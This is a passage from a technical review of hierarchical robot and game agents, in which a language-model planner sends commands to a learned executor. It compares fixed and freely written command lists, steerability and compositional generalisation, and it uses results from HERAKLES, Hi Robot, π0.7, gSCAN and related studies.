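A new entry in this list therefore means only that a model considered the skill necessary for the task. CHASE, by contrast, adds a learned skill to its list only after the skill passes a test.

### Adding a goal once the agent has mastered it

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also lets the planner rely on a skill only once the executor can perform it. The agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft, with the usual enemies removed. The planner is the language model Mistral 7B, and the executor is a small network with two million parameters. At first the planner can choose only elementary actions, so to make a wooden pickaxe it has to direct the agent to collect wood three times, place a table and craft the tool.

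When the planner reaches a goal this way, the system joins up all the actions from the attempt and trains the executor to reach the same goal directly. "Place table" can then become a single instruction inside a longer plan. A second copy of the language model estimates how likely the executor is to succeed at each goal g in the present state s. At every step, the goal appears among the planner's options with this probability:

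p(g) = max(estimated chance of success in s, ε)

If the executor succeeds at placing a table 30% of the time, the planner gets that option on about 30% of steps. If it succeeds 95% of the time, the planner gets the option almost always. The small number ε keeps difficult goals from disappearing altogether. If every goal were available from the start, the planner would learn to avoid the ones that fail and might never return to them. SayCan used its estimates of success to rank a fixed list, whereas HERAKLES uses such estimates to decide what is on the list. The planner then picks an option through restricted decoding.

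After 30,000 planner steps, HERAKLES made the wooden pickaxe in 93% of tests. A language model that could use only elementary actions succeeded in about 0%, and a two-level agent whose planner issued learned vectors succeeded in 10%. When the researchers changed the wording to "create wood pickaxe", HERAKLES still succeeded in 88% of tests.

Crafter's labels have a clear meaning because the game checks them. "Place table" counts as done when the agent has placed a table, however a person would describe its behaviour. Such a check requires a program that can detect success, which is easy to write for placing a table in Crafter and much harder for cleaning a desk.

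### What stays closed when a list grows

HERAKLES's list grows only in the sense that the agent gradually gets access to more of it. Carta and colleagues specified its ten goals and the elementary actions before training, so a person could read every possible instruction in advance. In Uni-Skill, a model can add any skill it can describe, so nobody can know in advance what the list will later contain. Once the model has finished adding skills, though, the planner has to work with those on the list, which is closed for the length of one task.

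Someone who wants to approve every instruction before a robot can use it could do so once, at the start, with HERAKLES. With Uni-Skill, they would have to approve each skill the model proposed, which is still far less work than reading every sentence from a planner that writes freely. Adding a skill is also a natural time to test it, with a test like the one in CHASE, and the result stays useful for as long as the skill is on the list. A planner that writes freely has no such natural time for testing, because any of its sentences may be new and it may never write the same one again.

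## Robots whose planner may write any command

Several recent robots have no fixed list of instructions. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, writes the next command in its own words, and a VLA tries to carry it out. No program checks the command or maps it to a permitted one. This saves the work of writing and extending a list, but a new command is useful only if the VLA responds to it correctly.

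### Conversations invented for training

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes an early robot of this kind. If a user asks for a vegetarian sandwich without tomatoes, the planner turns the request into short commands for the executor, such as "pick up one slice of bread". The planner and executor both start from the same small vision-language model. The planner writes a command every second and whenever the user says something. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues later recommended a longer timer, of four to eight seconds.

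Shi and colleagues started with recordings of people operating the robots remotely. They cut these into skills lasting one to three seconds and gave each a label, such as "pick up the lettuce". The recordings didn't include user requests, so they gave another vision-language model the camera images and the label, and had it invent a request that could have led to this step, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" They then trained the planner to produce the label from the images and the request.

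The invented conversations widen the range of requests the planner can handle, but the commands it learns to write are still the labels from the recordings. Although it could produce any sentence, training makes it more likely to write sentences that the executor has also trained on, so in practice it may behave much like a planner choosing from a long, implicit list.

Users can correct the robot while it works. In one test, the robot picked up a bowl while clearing a table, and the user said "that's not trash". The planner received this sentence with the current images, which it needed to work out what "that" meant, and the robot put the bowl back down. The planner can also write a spoken reply. The system plays the reply to the user but removes it from the command sent to the executor, so the robot may not do what the reply says.

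Shi and colleagues tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. On average, Hi Robot's accuracy on this measure was more than 40% higher than the same executor's with GPT-4o as its planner.

This comparison can't show whether free-form commands gave Hi Robot its advantage, because the planners differed in two ways. GPT-4o's prompt told it to choose among the most common skill labels, and GPT-4o hadn't trained on data from the robots, as Hi Robot's planner had. GPT-4o also didn't always keep to its list, and one of its commands was "pick up bermuda triangle". A list in a prompt doesn't prevent a model from writing other commands, whereas SayCan's planner could issue only listed labels.

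When the planner was trained without the invented conversations, its commands fitted the images but ignored what the user had ruled out, such as pickles. A single-level VLA trained on the same conversations often went back to clearing everything off the table. When an expert typed the commands in place of the planner, the executor made almost no mistakes, so most failures came from the planner's choice of commands.

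The expert could pick the commands that seemed most likely to work on this robot. The planner had no direct way to do that. As Shi and colleagues point out, each level learns about the other's abilities only through the training examples.

### Adding pictures and coaching

The robotics company Physical Intelligence, which developed Hi Robot with university researchers, has since built an executor that takes more than a sentence as input. The model described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) receives the overall task ("peel vegetables") and the next step ("pick up the peeler"), along with a target speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a field marking whether the robot is making a mistake. During training, these last fields describe how well each recording went, so the model can learn from clumsy recordings without copying them. In use, the team always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes.

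Written commands leave out details that a robot needs. For example, "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the hand should grip the handle. To supply such details, a second model can use the command and the current camera images to generate pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, including views from the robot's wrist cameras. The executor then receives these pictures along with the command.

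Ai and colleagues tested whether the executor follows the words of an instruction. In the training data, the robot always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate tub. When asked to do the reverse, π0.7 followed the instruction much better than the company's earlier models, which tended to repeat the familiar behaviour. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though it had only practised the other direction. To succeed at this task, it needed the generated pictures as well as the instruction.

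A person can also act as the planner. A coach guided the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the team had collected no robot data, by giving commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer" one at a time. The team then trained a planner on the coach's commands. On five such tasks, the trained planner did about as well as the live coach, and nobody had to operate the arms to record new data.

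Coaching deals with the problem that Hi Robot's planner had. The coach finds out by trial which sentences the executor follows, and the planner learns from the record. Even with coaching, robots are less reliable on new tasks than on old ones. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data, and 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. They add that with a dataset this large, it is hard to be sure that a task is unseen.

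### Imagining the result of a command

A planner can also write a command that the executor follows well but that is wrong for the task. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) write in *τ0-VLA* that "the robot may execute the wrong subtask perfectly". Their planner can compare several commands before choosing one.

The planner first writes a single command. If the word probabilities suggest low confidence, the system starts a search. The planner writes N candidate commands, a second model generates an image of the scene after each one, and a third rates the result on a five-point scale from clearly wrong to clearly correct. The system keeps the best B candidates and repeats the process from their generated scenes. With N = 3, B = 2 and two rounds, it generates 3 outcomes in the first round and 6 in the second.

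Suppose the robot is making milk tea and the candidates are "pour the tea", "seal the cup" and "insert the straw". The image for "seal the cup" would show a lid on a cup without tea, so it should get a low rating. A fourth model then reads the remaining candidates and writes the final command, which can be one of them or something new.

Each task had ten trials per method. With the search, successes rose from 5 to 7 for making milk tea, from 6 to 9 for putting four books in order of height, and from 5 to 7 for cleaning a room. The total rose from 16 of 30 to 23 of 30, a difference of about two standard errors. The clearest gain in choosing commands was on book arrangements that were not in the training data, where the planner picked the right next step 50% of the time without the search and 74% with it.

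Free-form writing probably contributed little to the result with the books. The robot swaps two books at a time, and four books make only six pairs, so a list of six commands would have covered every swap. Cai and colleagues also trained the executor on 40,115 hours of robot data, then specialised it by fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations for each task.

Adding a planner, without the search, raised the average success rate on four long tasks from 27.5% to 45%. More than half of that gain came from one cooking task, where successes rose from 0 to 4 out of 10. Salt is hardly visible once it is in the pan, so the executor on its own tended to add it twice or not at all. The planner keeps a written record of completed steps, which showed whether the salt had been added.

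SayCan's affordance scores estimate whether the executor will manage a step, but this search does not. Its image-generating model learned from pairs of pictures taken at the start and end of recorded steps, so it predicts how the scene will look once a step is complete. When the hierarchical system failed at milk tea, it was usually while attaching the lid or inserting the straw, and a better choice of command wouldn't help much with that.

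### Six ways to command a robot arm

In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that good reasoning in the planner is wasted if the executor can't act on it. A planner might work out that the robot should grasp an object at a particular spot, but this only helps if the executor can follow commands that specify a spot. The range of different commands that an executor follows reliably is called its steerability.

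They trained executors on six styles of command:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" |
| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" |
| Atomic motion | "move left" |
| Gripper trace | "move to [130, 75], [126, 59], [120, 47], [104, 36]" |
| Point | "close the gripper at [126, 64]" |
| Combination | "move down to the mushroom at [x, y] and grasp it" |

The numbers are coordinates in the camera image on a scale from 0 to 255, with the distance from the left given first and the distance from the top second. A trace lists places the gripper should pass through, while a point only marks a relevant place, such as an object's position. All six styles are text, so any language model can write them.

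The team started from Bridge, an existing collection of recordings from a small robot arm, with 38,000 task labels, and recorded no new robot behaviour. One model listed up to four objects in each scene and marked them in the first image, and another tracked them through the video. A small detector, trained on 100 images the team had marked by hand, found the gripper. A program translated the arm's movements into phrases such as "move left".

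Gemini 2.0 then received all this and divided each recording into subtasks, 206,000 in total. In a second pass, it rewrote each subtask in the various styles, using the tracked positions, which produced nearly 2 million commands, or almost ten per subtask. During training, each frame came with a command drawn at random from those that fitted it. The same arm movement might come with "reach for the carrot" in one training step and "move left" or a pair of coordinates in another.

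A model produced the labels, and some are wrong. In the prompt for the second pass, Chen and colleagues warn Gemini that the object detector sometimes marks the wrong one of two similar objects, and tell it to use the gripper's path to work out when this has happened. They don't report how often Gemini got this right.

Relabelling adds new ways to ask for the recorded movements but no new movements, so the method depends on recordings with varied behaviour. According to the paper, it can't easily be applied to LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks, because the recordings of each task are too similar.

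### A person in the planner's place

To find out how much the executor could do with good commands, Chen and colleagues had a person write them. The person watched the robot and could interrupt it at any time to type a new command, clicking on the image to fill in coordinates. Commands had to be at least two seconds apart so that the person couldn't control the arm directly.

When the person could use any style, the robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time, including on tasks with objects whose names don't appear in Bridge and tasks with objects in unusual places. The person then repeated the test with one style at a time. Every other style did better than task labels alone, but none was best for every kind of task. Points and traces worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the executor doesn't need to know the name of something the planner can point to. Atomic motions worked best for tasks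 involving left and right, and were the best single style overall. Subtask phrases never came first, though they were reliable for familiar steps, such as reaching for a known object.

Motions did surprisingly well, given that "move left" is vague and the person could give only one command every two seconds. They seem to have worked because the executor doesn't treat them literally. With an empty gripper, "move left" typically makes the arm go left and down towards something it can grasp. If the gripper is holding an object, the arm may go left and up towards a container. Leftward movements in the recordings were nearly always part of some task, so the executor learned the movement and the task together.

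The near-perfect score shows that suitable commands exist for these tasks, but not that a model can find them, because the person could look at the scene, notice what had failed and try something else.

### Replacing the person with a model

In the first of two tests with a model as the planner, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to write a short explanation and then a command. They built one executor from OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and another from π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. The table compares them with standard versions of both models that had trained on the Bridge recordings with ordinary labels:

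| System | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard OpenVLA, no planner | 50.5 |
| Standard π0.5, no planner | 61.3 |
| OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning before acting | 77.5 |
| Planner without explanations, steerable OpenVLA | 66.7 |
| Planner with explanations, steerable OpenVLA | 84.6 |
| Planner with explanations, steerable π0.5 | 83.7 |

The standard errors are between 3 and 5 points, so the lead over the standard models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7-point lead over the single model that reasons before acting could be.

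The steerable version of OpenVLA, with its planner, improved most over standard OpenVLA where ordinary labels are least useful. Success rose from 8% to 83% when the target was in an unusually high place, and from 11% to 67% when the robot had to reach towards a bottle of ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, none of which is named in Bridge. It rose only from 72% to 89% when the robot had to put familiar vegetables in a pot or bowl. The planner did this without learning which style of command suits which situation, because the style in each training example was chosen at random.

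In the second test, the planner was Gemini 3.0 without fine-tuning. Its prompt explained the strengths and weaknesses of each command style except traces, which Gemini wrote badly. The planner also received the earlier images and commands, so it could change style when a command failed. Chen and colleagues compared it with what they call a SayCan-like planner, which also used Gemini 3.0 and the same kind of history but was given examples of subtask phrases only.

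The name is a little misleading, because this planner writes freely and has no affordance scores. Both planners in the comparison can write any sentence, but they differ in the kinds of command described to them. The comparison therefore tests the executor's side of the interface, and doesn't compare a fixed list of commands with freely written ones.

The scores are the average share of each task's steps that the robot completed. The table gives five of the ten prompts and the overall average:

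| Prompt | Standard OpenVLA, no planner (%) | Subtask phrases only (%) | Several styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the hammer on the towel | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Put the screw on the plate | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Stack the pots | 45 | 85 | 95 |
| Make the mushroom the only object on the plate | 35 | 70 | 100 |
| Put food in the blue pot, stuffed toys in the tan pot | 50 | 37 | 67 |
| All ten prompts | 48 | 64 | 84 |

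The overall gap of 20 points between the two planners is about three standard errors, but single rows are much less certain. The percentages for the hammer would fit five trials with two scored steps each, in which case one planner succeeded at 6 of the 10 steps and the other at 8. The overall score was 84% when Gemini could reason before answering and 78% when it was told not to, a difference that could be due to chance.

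Some of the 20 points may have come from other differences between the prompts. Chen and colleagues say the planners differ only in the restriction to subtask phrases, but the published prompt for the planner with several styles also required it to switch styles after repeated failures and gave it a command that returns the arm to its starting position. The subtask planner's prompt contains neither the requirement nor the command. Returning to the starting position could help a stuck robot whatever style of command comes next.

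### The hammer and the mushroom

The hammer task shows how subtask phrases can fail. The robot has to put a hammer on a towel, and a toy mushroom is nearby. The planner writes "reach for the hammer". No label in Bridge contains the word "hammer", and the arm goes to the mushroom.

A planner limited to subtask phrases can identify this error from the next image. It can write "drop the mushroom", which works because mushrooms are common in the training data. But it must then send the arm somewhere else, and its only phrase for that is "reach for the hammer", which already sent the arm to the mushroom.

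The published record of the screw task shows the same loop in full. The planner wrote "Grasp the screw" four times. The robot picked up a corn cob twice and then a mushroom twice, and each time the planner noted the mistake and had the robot release the object. The planner described the scene accurately throughout, but none of its commands brought the gripper to the screw. This may be why the robot made less progress on this task with the subtask planner than the standard executor made without a planner.

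In the hammer task, the planner with several styles noted that the robot kept confusing the hammer with the vegetable, that the hammer was further right, and that the gripper was too low. It wrote "move right and up to the hammer handle". The executor could follow "right and up" even if it did not recognize the word "hammer".

### The executor sets the limit

The formula for a two-level agent shows why better reasoning couldn't break the loop. The agent's probability of taking an action is a weighted average of the executor's probabilities, and an average can't be larger than its largest member:

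π(a | o) = Σₘ I(m | o) · E(a | m, o) ≤ maxₘ E(a | m, o)

Suppose the executor moves towards the hammer with probability 0.1 when given the best subtask phrase and 0.7 when given "move right and up to the hammer handle" (invented numbers). A planner that writes only subtask phrases then can't raise the probability of this movement above 0.1 on any attempt, however well it understands the scene. Allowing it to write any sentence raises the limit to 0.7, but only because this executor was trained on motion commands. If the executor had been trained only on subtask phrases, the probability might still be 0.1 with the new sentence, and the planner would gain nothing from being allowed to write it.

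Freely written commands therefore help only to the extent that the executor can follow them, and the planner has to find the ones that work.

The planner still has difficulty finding commands that work. Chen and colleagues attribute most of their system's remaining failures to the planner's limited understanding of what the executor can do. For example, just after the robot has put an object down, the planner may write the correct next step, but the executor picks the same object up again. A command to move away without grasping anything would avoid this, but the planner, Gemini, rarely found it. More detailed commands don't always help. According to the planner's prompt, an overly specific command may be too unlike the training data for the executor to follow.

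### Commands that need the picture

The extra control makes the plan harder to read. From "pick up the carrot", a reader can tell which object the robot is after without seeing the room. The planner wrote the trace in the table of styles during a task with a watermelon. The first number falls from 130 to 104 and the second from 75 to 36, so the gripper should move left by about a tenth of the image's width and up by about 15% of its height. Without the image, nobody could tell that the gripper was heading for the watermelon.

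Motion phrases can mislead, even though they look easier. A reader would expect "move left" only to move the arm left, but this executor may also reach down for whatever is there. If two objects are on that side, neither the reader nor the planner can predict from the words which one the arm will go to.

Better logging would recover much of what the coordinates leave out. When Gemini is the planner, it first writes a command with a description in place of the coordinates, such as "pick up the object at <mushroom>". A separate request to Gemini then replaces the description with a position in the image. A log should keep the description, the coordinates and the image, so that a reader can see which object the planner meant and check whether the coordinates fall on it. The fine-tuned planner writes coordinates directly, so the only record of the intended object would be the explanation it writes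 before each command. It learned to write these explanations from examples that Gemini wrote after being told the correct subtask, so they may sound right without being the reason for the command.

Commands that use coordinates also get past safety checks based on particular words. A rule against the word "knife", like the one in Grounded Decoding, would allow "pick up the object at [126, 64]" even if that object was a knife. A safety check for such commands has to use the image too.

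## Instructions in combinations never seen in training

Even a list of the 100 most common MiniRTS instructions leaves out "Build 3 catapults". Supporters of planning in language expect an agent to fill such gaps by recombining words it already knows. This takes two abilities. The planner has to compose the new sentence, and the executor has to carry out a sentence it has never met. If no other instruction would do, the two probabilities multiply:

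P(success) = P(planner issues the sentence) · P(executor carries it out | sentence)

A planner that chooses from a fixed list can't issue a sentence that isn't on it. A planner that writes freely might issue that sentence 80% of the time, but if the executor carries out new sentences correctly only 10% of the time, the agent succeeds 8% of the time. An executor that carried them out correctly 90% of the time would help either kind of planner, because someone could add the sentence to the list.

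### An executor that reads the words

The planner of Jiang and colleagues treats the instructions on its list as unrelated options, even when they share most of their words. Any benefit from recombining words therefore has to come from the executor, which processes each instruction word by word with a recurrent network.

The executor pushes coloured objects around a simulated table. Each instruction describes an arrangement to produce, such as "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?" After each push, a program lists the instructions that the push has satisfied, and the system stores the push as a successful example of each one. The score is the number of instructions completed in 100 steps.

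Jiang and colleagues replaced the words in the instructions with two kinds of code. In the first test, they gave each of 600 instructions its own one-hot code, then split each instruction across up to 20 codes, as if it had 20 unrelated synonyms. The executor got worse as the number of codes grew, although the number of distinct instructions stayed the same. The executor that read words improved when paraphrases raised its number of instructions above 10,000.

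The second kind of code was a vector from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructed the sentences perfectly, so each vector contained all the information in its sentence. But the vectors for similar sentences didn't necessarily have reusable parts.

Jiang and colleagues then held out some instructions from training. One split held out a random 30%. The other held out every instruction with the word "red" in its first half, so the executor might train on red balls behind a green sphere but not on green balls behind a red one. These are the average numbers of instructions completed:

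| Held-out instructions | Words: training / held out | Autoencoder vectors: training / held out |
|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 21.5 / 21.5 | 6.3 / 5.8 |
| "Red" in the first half | 20.1 / 8.1 | 7.5 / 0.8 |

Random actions completed about 0.2. On the random split, the executor that read words kept its full score, probably because other training sentences contained the same words in the same positions. On the harder split, it kept 40% of its score, slowing from about one instruction every 5 steps to one every 12, while the executor with vectors kept 10%. The executor that read words could clearly use "red" in a new position, but much less well than in a familiar one.

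A difference in training complicates the comparison with the vectors. The recurrent network learned together with the executor, so it could adapt to the task, whereas the autoencoder had apparently been trained beforehand. This may explain some of the large gap on familiar instructions.

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues also tried a planner that generates its instructions. They trained a network on 10,000 sampled instructions to turn ten numbers into a sentence, and the planner learned to choose the numbers. On a task that required ordering objects by colour, this planner did about as well as one that chose from a fixed list. The list already covered the spatial relations between the objects, so new sentences could add little. The generator also tended to leave out some kinds of sentence, which may have hurt its performance. The list planner used a simpler training method than in the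 main experiments.

### A planner that writes instructions for unseen tasks

In *Ask Your Humans*, Chen, Gupta and Marino (2020) trained a planner to write its own instructions, then tested it on tasks it hadn't seen in training. Their agent plays a crafting game on a 5-by-5 grid, where it has 100 steps to collect tools, mine materials and make items at workbenches. Online workers played the game, typing each instruction before carrying it out. They produced 5,601 games and about 36,000 instructions for 14 items. Another 35 items, kept for testing, share materials or steps with these. For example, an agent that has trained on cobblestone stairs and iron ingots may have to make a cobblestone ingot.

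At every time step, the planner writes an instruction using a vocabulary of 212 words. The executor receives the planner's internal vector after the last word, rather than the words themselves, along with an encoding of the grid, the inventory and the goal. Both levels first learn to imitate the workers. The planner then stays fixed while the executor continues learning by reinforcement on the 14 training items.

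The table gives success rates on the 35 unseen items, for which the agents had neither demonstrations nor rewards. Two of the baselines keep the upper level but replace its language training, one with reconstructing the current state of the game and the other with predicting the next state.

| Agent | 18 two-step items (%) | 17 longer items (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only, no planner | 46 | 0 | 23 |
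| Imitation and reinforcement learning, no planner | 81 | 27 | 55 |
| Upper level predicts the next state | 33 | 10 | 22 |
| Upper level reconstructs the current state | 55 | 4 | 30 |
| Planner writes instructions | 98 | 38 | 69 |

(The figures for longer items are approximate, since they follow from the two published averages.)

The state-predicting and state-reconstructing agents had matched the language agent on the training items, so their low scores here suggest that language made the upper level more reusable. But both also did worse than the agent with imitation and no planner, so the 14-point gap between that agent and the language agent is a fairer measure of what language added. The agent without a planner could recombine some of what it knew because it received the goal as a sum of word vectors, so "cobblestone ingot" shared parts with familiar goals.

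The 14-point gap may also be partly due to chance. The table of unseen items doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. In a related test, where the agents had demonstrations but no rewards for some items, the planner-less agent's success rate on three-step items had a standard deviation of 31 points across runs.

Chen, Gupta and Marino built a planner that chose from a fixed list of the 500 most frequent instructions, but they tested it only after imitation learning. It often selected "unknown" as a step, and they then dropped it because generated instructions were easier to interpret. After imitation learning alone, agents with language completed none of the unseen items. A bug later found in the code made the imitation results on familiar items too low, and it may have affected the results on unseen items too. *Ask Your Humans* therefore compares an agent that has language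 with agents that don't, and has no result for a fixed list on unseen items after reinforcement learning.

The sample plans also contain little new language. In the 13 published plans for unseen items, no instruction names the item the agent is making. The last instruction for a leather door is to go to the leather boots bench and craft leather, and the last for diamond leggings is to go to the diamond boots and press craft. Other plans end at an unnamed bench. The agent still made the right item in these examples, presumably because the executor also had the goal as an input.

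These plans recombine familiar instructions more than they recombine words. The order of steps is new, but a planner with a suitable fixed list could have issued much the same sentences. Longer or less familiar tasks depend more on the planner's choice of steps, and some failures began with a wrong choice, as when the planner directed the agent to craft an iron ingot for the goal "gold ingot".

### Known words that fail together

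Researchers who test the executor alone can control exactly which combinations the executor has seen in training. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) built such a test, gSCAN, in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. A network receives a command and a symbolic description of a small grid, and must produce the full sequence of actions. The commands combine verbs, colours, sizes, shapes and adverbs, as in "walk to the small red circle while spinning".

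One held-out combination was "pull" with "while spinning". The training data contained 68,700 examples of "pull" and 66,229 of "while spinning", but none with both. To walk while spinning, the agent makes four left turns before each step, so to pull an object while spinning, it has to make the same turns before each pull. A person who understood both parts could work this out. The network got 97.7% of commands exactly right when only the layout of the grid was new, and 22.7% when the command was to pull while spinning.

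Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, tried the same tests with a transformer in which the command and the grid could influence each other's encoding. The table compares the two networks on exact matches:

| What is new in the test | 2020 network (%) | 2021 network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the layout | 98 | 100 |
| The phrase "yellow square" | 55 | 100 |
| A red square as the target | 24 | 99 |
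| "Small" for a circle of the second-smallest size | 35 | 99 |
| "Push" with a particular heavy square | 93 | 100 |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 23 | 22 |
| A target to the south-west | 0 | 0 |
| "Cautiously", after one training example | 0 | 0 |

Both networks could reliably push the heavy square. In training they had pulled it many times and had pushed other heavy objects, and all of these tasks needed two actions per cell, so the same rule worked. Only the newer network reliably handled new combinations of colours, sizes and shapes. New combinations of actions remained difficult. On "pull while spinning", the newer network ended up in the right place 88% of the time but usually produced the wrong sequence of actions on the way.

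A success rate based only on where the agent ends up would not have shown this failure. Similarly, if a robot is told to carry a full cup "slowly", a test that checks only whether the cup arrives might not reveal that the robot moved too fast.

The remaining failures can be avoided. *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023), a later gSCAN study, compares earlier methods, including a network with separately trained modules for perception, navigation, interaction and changes in manner. This network did well on both adverb tests, but its builders had to decide in advance how to divide up the problem.

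Recombination is easier when the output is only text. SCAN, the predecessor of gSCAN, has no grid and only requires translating commands into action sequences. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) solved it by having a language model break a command such as "look opposite right thrice after walk" into shorter ones and build up the answer, using a few examples and no further training. A modern planner can therefore be very good at composing instructions even if its executor still has the difficulties that gSCAN measures.

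### Robots given swapped commands

Vision-language-action models start from networks already trained on large amounts of text and images, which may help them recombine words better than the gSCAN networks. Recent tests suggest they can lose much of this ability when they learn a new task from a narrow set of demonstrations.

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, used four coloured cubes and four coloured plates, which make 16 combinations. The robot trained only on the four with matching colours, such as putting the yellow cube on the yellow plate. The other 12 used the same words and the same individual skills. The table gives success on these 12 in simulation, for three robot models:

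| Training method | π0.5 (%) | π0 (%) | GR00T N1.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Light fine-tuning of the language and vision part | 46 | 1 | 3 |
| Picking and placing taught and commanded separately | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| CRAFT, the study's own method | 84 | 64 | 72 |

On the four familiar combinations, all three models scored almost 100% after full fine-tuning. In a test with a real robot, π0.5 completed 19 of 20 attempts at familiar combinations and 9 of 60 attempts at new ones. In one attempt, the robot was told to put the blue cube on the green plate, but it picked up the correct cube and put it on the blue plate.

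The demonstrations partly explain this. A robot could fit them perfectly by always putting the cube on the plate of the same colour and ignoring the word for the plate, so the test is harsh. But real collections of robot data have similar gaps. In the RT-1 data, for example, the robot picks up bananas but never moves them.

*LangForce* (2026) shows how little instructions may matter in training. A model trained and tested without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model given instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the model could usually work out the task from the image alone.

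The third row of the table is the most relevant to a two-level agent. It shows the results when the new task is split into two familiar commands, given one after the other, as a good planner would do. This helped, but success was still only 13–26%, and no more than 6% when the task also included pressing a button. The robot knew the command to put a cube on the green plate, but had never received it while holding a yellow cube. A familiar command can therefore still cause trouble when it is given in a new situation.

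CRAFT adds training examples for the missing combinations without new recordings. It takes an image from a demonstration and changes the instruction, for example from the yellow cube to the green one. No recording shows the right movement for this altered pair, so CRAFT uses the movement from a real recording of picking up the green cube. The network represents the current skill and the current scene with separate vectors. CRAFT combines the skill vector from the altered pair with the scene vector from the real recording, and trains the network to produce the recorded movement. To do this, the network has to turn the altered instruction into a skill vector that works for the green cube.

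If the change affects only a later step, such as the choice of plate, the original movement is still correct and the network must still produce it. With π0.5, training only on changes to the current skill gave 15% success on the new combinations, training only on changes to later steps gave 0.4%, and using both gave 84%. On the real robot, successes rose from 9 to 43 out of 60. The method assumes that every task has the same order of operations and that each skill appears somewhere in the demonstrations, so it covers new combinations but not new skills.

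Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, swapped verbs instead of destinations. In one of their four scenarios, a real robot learned to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back, with 16 demonstrations of each, and then had to rotate the banana. Each attempt earned one point each for choosing the right object, performing the right action and completing the task. π0.5 averaged 96% of the points on familiar pairs of verb and object and 38% on swapped pairs. Its usual mistake was to choose the right object but perform the wrong action, which earned 33%.

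The paper's own model, w²VLA, averaged 92% on the swapped pairs. It takes each command in two parts, a skill and an object. A frozen vision-language network uses the object's name to find it in the image, and the skill's name then shapes the movement at that place. During training, part of the visual input is hidden half the time, which makes it harder to predict the skill from the object's appearance. Without this masking, the score on swapped pairs in one scenario fell from 94% to 58%.

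The separation has drawbacks. When the team changed the camera's position in simulation, the success rate fell from 89% to 10%. With unfamiliar objects on the real robot, the model performed the right skill every time but sometimes failed to complete the task because the object's shape required a different movement.

*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) handles new combinations without retraining the executor. It guides the robot's hand to a position near the named object that resembles those in the executor's training data, then lets the executor take over. This raised success on new combinations by up to 57 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot. A planner could use this method without changing its sentences, since the correction happens between the command and the movement.

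Performance on new combinations varies with the model and the data. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small robot model, with each object in only three of five regions of the table. The model succeeded 44% of the time in those regions and 0% when the objects appeared in the other two. In *APT* (2026), π0.5 performed almost as well as before when the researchers replaced verbs or nouns or swapped objects between two tasks, as long as they gave one instruction at a time. It failed when a single prompt contained both tasks, a case where a planner that splits long requests into separate commands would help a great deal. Broader training also seems to help, since π0.7 could follow an instruction to put trash where it had always put dishes.

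### How much comes from writing freely

The measured gains on new combinations come mostly from how the executor encodes an instruction. In MiniRTS, an executor that read words beat one that used one-hot codes with the same planner. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, an executor that read words kept some of its ability when "red" moved to a new position. The planners in both cases chose from a list. w²VLA, whose list of skills is closed, similarly improves on swapped pairs by encoding the skill and the object separately.

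There is much less evidence about free generation. Jiang and colleagues report in an appendix that it showed no clear difference from a list, but their task didn't need new sentences. The agent in *Ask Your Humans* did better on unseen items than agents without language, but its published plans hardly used new wording. Neither result rules out a benefit in tasks where the list lacks an important instruction.

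When an executor can handle new combinations, a designer can often add them to a list easily by leaving a slot for the object's name, as GT-VLA and w²VLA do. Free generation is more valuable when there are too many useful combinations to list, as in BabyAI, or when nobody foresaw them. For example, an operator might need a robot to "hold the lid while the other arm pours", and the list may have no template that allows "while".

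An experiment could separate the effect of having new combinations available from the effect of writing instructions freely. It would test three planners with the same executor, trained without some combinations. The first planner would choose from a list without those combinations, the second would choose from the same list with them added, and the third would write its own instructions. Comparing the first two would show how much it helps to have those combinations available, and comparing the second and third would show whether writing freely helps beyond that.

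## How training on reward changes what instructions mean

Most of the planners and executors described so far learned their words by imitating people. Imitation keeps an agent close to the skill of the people it copies, so developers often continue training on a reward, such as a point for each game won. Jacob and colleagues did this with the MiniRTS agent, updating the planner and executor together. If the executor produces spearmen whenever the planner asks for swordmen and the agent wins, training reinforces the mismatch.

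### A game with two messages

Jacob and colleagues first worked through a very small case. The planner sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and chooses a button. Red is right for the triangle and blue for the square.

One number describes each level. θ_I is the probability that the planner names the right button, and θ_E is the probability that the executor pushes the button named. The pair succeeds if both do this or if neither does:

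P(right) = θ_I · θ_E + (1 − θ_I) · (1 − θ_E)

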